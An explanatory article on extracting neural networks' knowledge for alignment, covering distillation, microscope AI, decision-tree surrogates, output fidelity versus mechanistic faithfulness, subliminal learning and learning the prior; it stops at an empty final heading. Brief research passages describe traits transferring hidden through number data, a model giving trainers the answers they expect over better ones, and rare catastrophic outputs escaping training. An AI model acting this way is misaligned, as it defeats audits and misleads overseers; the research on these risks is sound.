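# What to extract a neural network's knowledge into: choosing the target of distillation for alignment

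## What it means to extract what a network knows

Knowledge extraction means converting a trained neural network into a form that people can read or a computer can check. Networks label images, play Go and continue text very well, but they do it by arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers, and a person learns almost nothing from reading those numbers. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) describes the central difficulty as finding an explanation that is more comprehensible than the network and still represents it faithfully. It is easy to meet only one of these requirements, for example with a copy of the network, which is no easier to read, or a one-line summary, which gets most cases wrong.

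The original network is the one whose knowledge is being extracted. The extraction target is what the process should produce (a decision tree, a text, a program, a second network or a set of pieces cut from the original's weights), together with the test that this output has to pass. Several plans for making advanced AI safe depend on such extraction. They differ on the target, and most importantly on whether it may be a separate model that does the job equally well or has to be an account of the original network itself.

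### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long formula, computed in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the output to the next layer. The multipliers, called weights or parameters, are the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with the input.

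To set the weights, a training program starts with random values. It then runs the network on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating these steps many thousands of times. No engineer writes a rule for recognising a 7. If the finished network contains something like such a rule, it is spread across the weights, and an ordinary loss does not favour a legible version over an illegible one.

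### Distillation

Loosely, distillation is any way of deriving a simpler model from a more complicated one. Most machine-learning papers use the word more narrowly, to mean training a small model to match a large one's outputs. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models. The standard loss comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who wanted models that needed little enough computation to serve a great many users.

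"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposes defining a model's knowledge as its learned mapping from inputs to outputs. According to the paper, people tend to identify this knowledge with the model's parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the model could change form and keep its knowledge. Under the proposed definition, any two models with the same mapping have the same knowledge, even if they compute it differently.

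The loss works on the last step of a classifier. The network computes one score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. Take a photograph of a BMW and suppose that the logits for "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot" are 10, 4 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At $T = 5$ they are about 70%, 21% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but now it is plain that the network finds a BMW more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, and a small model can learn from that. The full loss, with $\lambda$ as the share given to the correct labels, is

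$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the original network's and the small model's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $q_c^{(1)}$ is the small model's probability for the correct class $c$ at temperature 1. Without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would upset the balance between the terms, because the gradients from the first term shrink as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels.

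The first term is smallest when the small model assigns the same probabilities as the original to all the classes, including the wrong ones. The second adds a small reward for predicting the correct class. At very high temperatures, minimising the first term amounts to minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$, where $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the small model's and the original's logits, both centred on zero for each input. The formula uses nothing that the original computes between its input and its output. Some later methods do use these intermediate steps. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* mentions FitNets, which also train the small model's intermediate representations to be closer to the large one's.

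Output matching transfers a surprising amount. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units that made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way without regularisation, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened outputs at temperature 20. They then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. The small network misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised a single number, its bias for the class "3". They chose the size of that correction using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The small network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits. Transfer was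 less complete when the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, with an error rate of 47.3%, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

This success, though, doesn't help anyone understand the original network. The large network has about 2.4 million weights and the small one about 1.3 million, and nobody can read either. Distillation counts as extraction only when a person or a proof checker can work with the small model.

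### Microscope AI

An idea called microscope AI shows most clearly why alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, should want to extract what a network knows. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on behalf of Olah, who then led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team. Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was pretty accurate and credited the term to his colleague Nick Cammarata.

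The usual route to powerful AI is to build agents, systems that act in the world. The alternative is to use a network as a microscope. Researchers train it to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah's example was a version of Google Translate that would give users an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network, rather than just translating the sentences they type.

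Steven Byrnes, in the same thread, said the safety benefit comes from the system not modelling the consequences of its own outputs, which would rule out manipulation. A commenter called Ofer pointed out that a microscope also has to come from some training process, so it differs in how people use it afterwards, and the training itself still has to be safe. Byrnes regarded that as an open question. According to evhub, Olah himself agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he put most of his hope in other uses of interpretability, above all auditing. An auditor inspects a network before deployment and discards it if it has learned something dangerous.

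Learning from a network and auditing it put different demands on the extraction target. A linguist who extracts a true grammar from a translation network has gained something even if the network itself works in some other way. An auditor in the same position has gained very little, because a clean grammar that agrees with the network on every test sentence gives no assurance about what the network will do with the next one. (Unless, of course, the clean version replaces the network outright.)

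### Surrogates and reverse compilation

*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) formalises the two poles. Let $M$ be the original network. A conventional surrogate $S$ is a separate model that imitates the input-output behaviour of $M$, so that $S(x) \approx M(x)$. At the other pole, a structured surrogate must approximate both the original network's output $y(x)$ and its internal structure $h(x)$. It produces $\hat y(x)$ and $\hat h(x)$ such that $\hat y(x) \approx y(x)$ and $\hat h(x) \approx h(x)$.

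Chen and colleagues tried the structured kind themselves on a language model judging whether a claim is true. They convert each layer's activations for the last few words of the prompt into a score for how strongly they support "True" or "False", then combine these scores in a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. The graph's verdict matched LLaMA-13B's in up to 97% of cases, which is a measurement of $\hat y \approx y$. The scores come from the real activations, but Chen and colleagues designed the rule for combining them, and agreement on verdicts cannot establish that the language model combines them the same way.

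Olah was near the far end of this range. He pictured a reverse compiler that turns a network into code people can understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, yet faithful to the network. Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant producing identical outputs or capturing the important elements. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, replied after discussing the answer with Olah, though he did not claim to represent him. He wrote that faithfulness lies on a spectrum, and that rounding in computer arithmetic makes exact identity nearly impossible. His working definition was a readable network that can replace the original without affecting final accuracy. This allows rounding weights, or deleting those that make no difference to accuracy. He added that the team was not interested in "interpretable approximations of the original network".

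That definition alone is weaker than the sentence that follows it. Two networks can be equally accurate and get different images wrong, and the counts of 67 and 74 errors on MNIST don't show how many mistakes the two networks share. The procedure Goh described, rather than the definition, excludes surrogates, because it starts from the original network's weights and only tidies them.

It is unclear whether the procedure can work on large networks. Olah was hopeful partly because stronger image classifiers seemed to him to have crisper concepts, at least up to roughly human level. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who reviewed evhub's post for the forum's retrospective on 2019, was not persuaded. He noted that human concepts are easy for humans to understand, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

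### What a Go program knows

In his review, Filan suggested the game of Go as a test of microscope AI. Players had by then learned new corner openings by watching programs stronger than themselves, but as far as he knew, nobody had discovered anything new about Go by looking inside one. He also issued a public challenge to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The program had to be the current best (KataGo at the time), with a "silver medal" for understanding a former best program. Somebody who succeeded should be able to say, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copies its moves, and to write a new program that plays just like it without copying its parameters.

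Much of the discussion that followed was about the word "know". The commenter DirectedEvolution proposed perfect prediction of the program's moves as the criterion, but had to rule out running a second copy of the program and tracing through its code by hand, since both would meet it. Filan replied that he had been thinking of knowledge as propositions. He said that this knowledge should make prediction possible, with the help of a computer program if necessary, as long as the challenger wrote the program and it wasn't just a copy.

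Another commenter, interstice, doubted that the knowledge would fit into propositions worth having. A good part of it might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no reason to expect the weights to compress. Interstice also asked what it would mean to understand a chess endgame table, which lists the result of every position. Paul Christiano answered that such tables are a fairly easy case under a "lazy" version of the goal, because that version only requires an object that is legible at each point, even if it is gigantic overall, and "position X is a win for White" is perfectly legible.

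Richard Ngo questioned whether the challenge was feasible. Some readings of it seemed to him like converting an athlete's trained instincts into a list of statements, and he worried that several safety plans already relied on very optimistic expectations of interpretability. Filan agreed that the challenge was not obviously realistic and said he would be surprised if it took fewer than ten person-years. He said the statements could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y", which sounded to Ngo like a revival of the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades. Filan said he roughly knew what it meant for a program to know something, and that finding a satisfactory test was part of the challenge.

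Whether people understand the endgame table depends on the standard used. They already understand it by Christiano's lazy standard, but they never will if understanding it means carrying the knowledge in their heads.

### Output fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

Addition is a simple case in which the usual tests for what a network "knows" give different results. Suppose a network adds whole numbers column by column, carrying the one. We could extract its knowledge into a table of answers to the 100 sums of two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, or into the carry rule: add each column from the right, write down the last digit, and carry any ten. Both agree with the network on all 100 sums. The table has no entry for 27 + 38, but the rule gives 7 + 8 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so 65, which is also the network's answer.

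Output fidelity is how often, or how closely, the extraction target matches the original network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Both the table and the rule have 100% output fidelity on the single-digit sums. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the target to reach its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original, which only the rule does here.

Now suppose the network had memorised the 100 answers and contained no carrying. The carry rule would still score 100% on the single-digit sums and would still be the better adder, but it would be a false account of this network. An auditor who relied on it would expect the network to answer 65 for 27 + 38, when the network might give any answer.

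Testing on more inputs exposes many such mismatches, but not all of them. A program that adds 27 and 38 by starting at 27 and counting up 38 times also gets 65. It gives the same answer as the carry rule for every sum and differs only in the steps it takes.

Current methods have this problem. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, discusses transcoders, which are readable components trained to imitate a layer of the original network. Each transcoder has to reproduce the original's real intermediate state, which limits how much its mechanism can differ, just as two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. The note nonetheless constructs cases in which the transcoder's mechanism differs from the original's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*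 reports a related failure in a toy network whose mechanism is known. There, a variant of the method rewrites a computation of several sequential steps as a sum of one-step computations while still matching the network's behaviour.

### Three choices

Anyone proposing an extraction method has to choose what form the extracted knowledge will take. Forms that somebody can read range from a single sentence, like the carry rule in addition, to millions of lines of code, like the Linux kernel.

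Researchers extracting a network's knowledge also have to choose whether to check the result against the correct answers or against the network's outputs, activations or weights. A decision tree trained to copy a network only has to match its outputs, whereas components split out of the network's weights have to add up to those weights.

They also have to choose the inputs. The 97% for latent debate was measured on true-or-false claims, and the table's 100% was measured on very simple sums.

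## Decision trees trained to copy a network's outputs

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. The result of each test determines the next one, until the path reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Because anyone can trace a prediction from top to bottom, trees were one of the first forms into which researchers tried to extract a network's knowledge. They usually train the tree as a surrogate for the network, which Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) call model distillation in *Explainable Deep Learning*.

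Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published the best-known early method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). A tree that learns from data alone runs short of examples as it grows, because every test divides them. After ten even splits, 60,000 examples come down to about 59 per branch, which is often too few to choose a good test. TREPAN addresses this by querying the network while the tree grows. When too few examples reach a branch, it generates new inputs that would reach that branch and uses the network to label them.

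### Soft decision trees

A label is only the network's top answer. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, also used its probabilities for the other classes, by training a tree on a blend of the correct labels and the network's predictions, much as in the distillation loss. This required a tree that gradient descent can train, so they made the tests soft. Each inner node $i$ holds a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$, with one weight per input number, and a bias $b_i$. It sends the input $\mathbf{x}$ to the right with probability

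$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together, whereas ordinary tree-building programs choose one split at a time. Left to itself, it tended to get stuck with nodes that sent nearly everything the same way, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits, which weakens further down the tree.

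The tree classifies an image using the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but explaining a prediction would then involve every filter in the tree. The test accuracies were as follows (the Letter network is an ensemble, and the paper gives no network accuracy for Connect4).

| Dataset | Network | Tree trained on the data | Distilled tree |
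|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Letter (measurements of printed capitals) | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Connect4 (who wins from a board position) | – | 78.63% | 80.60% |

Distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between tree and network on MNIST, but only about a sixth of it on Letter. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the tree agrees with the network, but the accuracies put bounds on it. On MNIST the two disagree on between 2.4% and about 4% of the test images. On Letter they disagree on at least 14.9% of the test cases, which is a lot for a tree meant to express what the network knows.

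Smaller trees are easier to read. Frosst and Hinton show a tree of depth 4 in which one node only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places where a 3 would close up into an 8. The first filter of their Connect4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre, which is a small discovery about the game. But the MNIST accuracy comes from a tree of depth 8, which has 255 filters of 784 weights each, and a single explanation is a path through eight of them.

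Frosst and Hinton write that their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. They recommend making predictions with the tree itself, and accept the loss in accuracy where people must be able to explain each decision. This is consistent, because a tree that replaces the network doesn't have to describe accurately how the network works.

### Reaching a tree through the weights

Both methods treat the network as a box that returns answers. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks how much easier the job becomes for someone who can open it. The paper defines PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the theory of learning from examples. Let $f$ be the original network and $g$ a model from some simpler class, such as small decision trees. The error of $g$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

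$$\text{err}(g) = \Pr\big[\,f(x) \neq g(x)\,\big], \qquad x \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{D}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the inputs. A distillation algorithm receives $f$, including its weights, and random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. It succeeds if, for any $\mathcal{D}$, it returns a $g$ with error at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Learning is defined the same way, except that the algorithm receives the labels $f(x)$ instead of $f$ itself. Distillation is never harder than learning, because a distillation algorithm can use $f$ to compute the labels and then learn from them.

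Extracting a function from a trained network can be far easier than learning it from data. For example, a function of $d$ yes-or-no variables may depend on only $k$ of them. Computer scientists conjecture that finding such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of $d^k$ steps, which is ten billion when 5 of 100 variables matter. If a network has already learned the function, one can find two inputs that get different answers, change half of the variables on which they differ, see whether the answer changes, and keep halving until a single relevant variable is left. The exponent on $d$ then no longer grows with $k$. This method only needs to query the network, as TREPAN does.

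For decision trees queries are not enough, because the general problem stays NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none. Boix-Adserà gets around this with an assumption about the network's insides, the linear representation hypothesis. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all the network's activations on input $x$. The hypothesis holds for a feature $g$ if some list of coefficients $\mathbf{w}_g$ of limited size, $\|\mathbf{w}_g\| \le \tau$, satisfies

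$$\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\varphi(x) = g(x)\quad\text{for all } x$$

A weighted sum of the activations gives the feature. A tree's relevant features are the partial paths from its root, such as "$x_3$ is true and $x_7$ is false".

The algorithm starts from the empty path and extends it by every possible single condition. For each candidate path, it fits a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations, and drops the path if the fit is poor. It extends the remaining paths by one more condition, probes again, and repeats this up to the depth of the tree. The number of paths stays manageable because, as Boix-Adserà proves, a network can represent only a limited number of them with small coefficients. A second stage assembles the remaining paths into the tree that agrees with the network most often. If the inputs are uniformly random, the running time is polynomial in the number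 of inputs and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

To test this, Boix-Adserà generated random trees over 100 inputs, trained a network on examples from each, and tried to recover the tree from the network. At depth 5 there are about 2.5 billion possible paths. The algorithm probed about 540,000 of them and recovered trees whose accuracy rounded to 100% in four cases out of five and was 97% in the fifth. With only about 8,000 probes, accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%.

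So a separate extraction target can still be reached through the network's internals, with a fraction of the computation needed by a search that ignores them. The tree must still be tested by whether its outputs agree with the network's. A successful probe shows that a partial path can be read off the activations, but the network might not use it. The networks in the experiment were also chosen to suit the method, since each had learned a function that was a small tree. Boix-Adserà says that networks also learn functions no small tree can express, and hopes to extend the approach to richer kinds of model.

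The paper then suggests a way to rank kinds of models by interpretability. One kind counts as at least as interpretable as another if every model of the first kind can be efficiently converted into a model of the second. By that standard, a network that computes a tree and satisfies the hypothesis is as interpretable as the tree, even though nobody can read the network before it is converted.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

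A surrogate that closely matches a network might be expected to have learned most of what made the network worth training. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with a surrogate even simpler than a tree, a linear formula. The linearity score of a network $f$ is

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

where $g$ is the linear formula that best fits the network's outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that $g$ does no better than always guessing the network's average output. The usual measure of predictive success, $R^2$, is the same calculation with the true values in place of the network's outputs.

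On artificial data following the curve $y = x\sin x$, the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 and had a linearity score of −0.01, as expected, because no straight line follows that curve. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network well. But the surrogate predicted the actual costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

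That last figure is odd. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate could score below the direct model only by copying network errors that vary linearly with the inputs. A gap of 0.11 would mean that such errors account for most of the 0.13 that the network leaves unexplained, and a simple linear correction would have removed them. The surrogate's low score may therefore be due in good part to this particular network, or to how Eshbaugh fitted and scored the models. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that score, because direct fitting gave 0.78, so hardly any linear formula could have kept the network's advantage, however high its fidelity.

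Eshbaugh trained the network for California house prices on the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 there and about the same in the top tenth of incomes, where the network had no training. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the top tenth, so the better predictor changed even though fidelity stayed about the same. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn about houses, but it may not matter to an auditor, who wants to know what the network will do even where it is wrong.

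Frosst and Hinton's distilled trees, by contrast, beat trees trained on the data alone. A likely reason is that few examples reach the nodes near the leaves of a deep tree, and the network's probabilities partly make up for the shortage. The data already contains enough examples to fit a linear formula with a handful of coefficients, so copying the network adds little and can still pass on its mistakes.

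### Rudin's objection and exact copies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" in some cases, because a surrogate that always agreed with the original would equal it, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong has no good reason to trust any of them.

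Her other complaint is that a surrogate can give the right outputs while using different features from the original model. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model can imitate COMPAS using race even if COMPAS itself uses only those two. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. ProPublica drew a conclusion about mechanism from evidence of output fidelity.

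Rudin would rather have people train an interpretable model from the start. She reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In general, she expects little loss of accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. On the Letter dataset, however, the best soft tree was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the networks, so using an interpretable model reduces accuracy on at least some tasks.

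Rudin allows an exception to the claim that explanations must be wrong, since an explanation can be completely faithful if the original model is itself interpretable. Researchers in combinatorial optimisation build surrogates that are exactly equivalent to the original, so the argument from disagreement doesn't apply to them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews several of these methods. One produces "born-again trees", single trees that give the same prediction as an ensemble of trees on every possible input. Another, by Emine and colleagues (2025), shrinks an ensemble by reweighting its trees so that many get a weight of zero. It proposes a smaller ensemble and searches for an input on which the old and new versions disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input as a constraint and tries again, stopping once it proves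 that no such input exists.

Most of this work starts from ensembles of trees. For neural networks, Vidal and Ferry describe an exact pruning method by Serra and colleagues that looks for "stable" neurons. It removes neurons that output zero for every allowed input, and merges neurons that never output zero into the next layer, since they are linear. The resulting network is smaller but still not readable. Any network of this type also has an exactly equivalent tree, because once the tree has tested which neurons output zero, the rest of the computation is linear. But $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, which is over a billion for 30 neurons. Vidal and Ferry say that the scale of modern networks limits the direct use of such methods. Some recent work on ensembles guarantees equivalence only on inputs that resemble the data.

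Where exact equivalence can be achieved, it resolves the auditor's worry about the next input, because the surrogate's output will match the original's there too. The complaint about COMPAS remains, because two programs can agree on every input and still compute their outputs through different steps, like the two ways of adding 27 and 38.

### A second network as the summary

The other common surrogate is a student, a second network trained on the original's outputs. Its weights are no more readable than the original's, but it may be smaller, and people can at least read its training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which makes that data a poor guide to what the student has learned.

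Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a language model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these. They then asked the copy questions such as what its favourite animal was. In one of the stronger settings, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after.

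A short calculation explains why it should matter that the student is a copy. Suppose both networks start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait shifts the original's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by approximately $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step on those outputs, with squared error and step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap of this move with the original's shift is

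$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^\top J\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

which is never negative, whatever the inputs are about. Training on numbers can pull the student towards the weights that love wolves. If the student starts elsewhere, its derivatives are different and the overlap can have either sign. Even for copies, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, the guarantee covers a single step from the shared starting point, and real training takes many.

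*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that transfer does not require models to share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found no transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that it did. Tang and colleagues mainly used Pythia, a family of small language models available with different random initial weights and different orders of training data. In each run they compared the student with control students trained on numbers produced by an unbiased model.

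| Original and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurs in every row more often than chance would explain, but it is many times stronger within the same model. In OLMo, another model family, sharing initial weights had no special effect, and sharing training text was associated with slightly more transfer. Some of the signal came simply from how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the biased model's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference, and the OLMo students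 5% to 36%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues regard it as a by-product of LoRA, a form of training that takes little compute because it keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect peaked at medium-sized corrections and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% without the standard opening instruction. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a much smaller model while training all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

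All this makes a neural student a doubtful summary of the original network. Somebody who reads ten thousand lines of digits and finds nothing about wolves still doesn't know whether the student has acquired a preference for them. An auditor could examine the student instead of its data, but a student small enough to be easier to study has to differ from the original in size or architecture, and traits transfer weakly between models that differ in these ways. Between Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, the student beat every control in only 18% of runs, with a median gain of 1.9 points, so not finding a trait in the student is weak evidence that the original lacks it.

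The calculation about shared weights does not apply to a decision tree, because a tree and a network share no starting weights. A tree can still learn a bias from the network's probabilities, but that bias must be in the tree's tests or leaves, where a patient reader could find it.

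## Written background knowledge, judged by how well people predict with it

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2020) proposed extracting a network's knowledge into a text that people use themselves, rather than a decision tree or student network that a computer runs. The text contains background knowledge, and it counts as good if people who take it as given predict the data well. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, based on work she did with Christiano at OpenAI.

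Christiano's example is forecasting. Let $D$ be a set of questions from the last few years with their answers, and $D'$ a set of questions about the coming years. The usual method is to fit a network to $D$ and run it on $D'$. The network's answers to the new questions depend on its prior, meaning the assumptions it starts with. These come from details of training, such as a preference for small weights, and may be nothing like what a sensible person would assume. Barnes adds that people can only train a model on questions they can answer, so a model with more knowledge than they have may learn to give the answers they would give, even when its knowledge supports better ones.

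### The objective

If $D$ and $D'$ are both small, a person can read $D$ and forecast $D'$ without any machine learning. If only $D'$ is large, people can forecast a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate them and forecast the rest. People then do the generalizing from past to future, and the network only answers questions drawn from the same distribution as its training examples, which networks do well.

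The hard case is a $D$ with billions of examples, which nobody can read. Christiano's answer is to search for a text $z$ that carries the lessons of $D$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log \text{Prior}_H(z) + \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

$\text{Prior}_H(z)$ is how probable a person $H$ finds the text $z$, judging from the text alone. $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that the person gives to the correct answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, assuming $z$ is true. A text loses a lot of points on any question where it makes people confident in a wrong answer.

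*Notes on learning the prior*, a later critique, derives this formula from Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent given $z$, the probability of $z$ after seeing all of $D$ is proportional to $\text{Prior}_H(z)$ times the product of the $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$, and the formula is the logarithm of that. So $z^*$ is the text the person would find most probable if they could learn from the whole dataset, although they only judge one example at a time. David Krueger asked in the comments why nobody simply asks the person for that conclusion. Barnes answered that the person can't get through all of $D$, and that the point is to have the computer do that.

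Christiano wants $z$ to express uncertainty, for example that each case of a disease infects between 2 and 3 other people. The prior term then becomes a penalty for moving far from the person's initial beliefs. *Notes on learning the prior* says it is unclear how the procedures published so far could produce more than a single best guess.

### Huskies on snow and on grass

In Barnes's example, the people labelling photographs of dogs are familiar with dogs but can't name the breeds. Every husky in the labelled set $D$ stands on snow, while some of those in $D'$ stand on grass. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another as a photo with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half. Both fit $D$ equally well, and an ordinary network may well learn the second.

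As an invented example, suppose there are 100 husky photos, and with either text the labellers give the right label a probability of 0.9. Each text then scores $100 \times \log 0.9 = -10.5$ on those photos. If people find the wolf text a thousand times as plausible as its rival, its total score is higher by $\log 1000 = 6.9$, so it is chosen.

The snow text could also win. White pixels are easier to judge than a resemblance to wolves, and if the snow text allowed the labellers to be 97% sure, it would score −3.0 on the photos. That improvement of 7.5 would be enough to outweigh the prior. People's prior penalizes an absurd text by a fixed amount, while the data term grows with every example, so on a large dataset such a text needs only a slight advantage per photo. Photos of huskies on grass in $D$ would remove that advantage, but the method is meant for datasets that lack such photos.

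Labellers can't score every candidate text against every photo, so networks stand in for them during the search:

1. Labellers judge how plausible various texts are, and how plausible a label is for a photo if a given text is true. Barnes suggests having them compare pairs, since few people can put a number on such things. One network learns to imitate the first kind of judgement and another the second.
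2. A search program looks for the text with the highest total score according to these two networks.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, labellers judge those too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
4. Labellers receive the winning text $z^*$ and use it to label a random sample of $D'$. A third network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

Finding the text $z$ is a serious obstacle, because a text has no gradient to follow. Christiano and Barnes suggest that people could write and revise candidate texts while a model learns to imitate how they explore. Christiano thought that finding $z$ might still be much harder than fitting a network to $D$ directly, which would make the method uncompetitive. Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and neither post reports an experiment.

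### A score that ignores the original network

The formula contains no original network. A network already trained on $D$ serves only as a benchmark, since Christiano wants predictions at least as good as the ones it would give. A text that leads people to those predictions by completely different reasoning scores just as well. In the addition example, people would probably prefer the carry rule to a table of 100 memorised answers, even if the network contained only the table. An auditor can therefore learn very little from $z$ about a network that is already in use. Barnes compares the method to microscope AI, except that people search directly among objects they can understand instead of first training a network and then extracting such an object from it.

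The method's advantage is that people make their predictions with $z$. Richard Ngo asked how it differed from training an oracle to predict the future and explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing would force the oracle's explanations to match its real reasoning, so they might not show how it will behave on new questions. Another commenter, Sanghyeon Seo, illustrated the difference with a war in which an army of 50 has beaten an army of 5, and an army of 150 has beaten an army of 15. "The larger army wins" fits both results, but so does "an even number beats an odd number". People find the first much more plausible, so it goes into $z$, and anyone can see that it predicts 50 will beat 10.

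The final network, which imitates the labellers, is as unreadable as any other and could reach their answers by different steps. In Daniel Kokotajlo's example of how it might still do harm, the network learns from $N$ answers and then gives $10N$ more, with a $1/(10N)$ chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It has a roughly 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method only guarantees good behaviour on average and needs something else to deal with rare failures, but argued that without the method people wouldn't even have the knowledge to tell good behaviour from bad.

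### Texts too long to read

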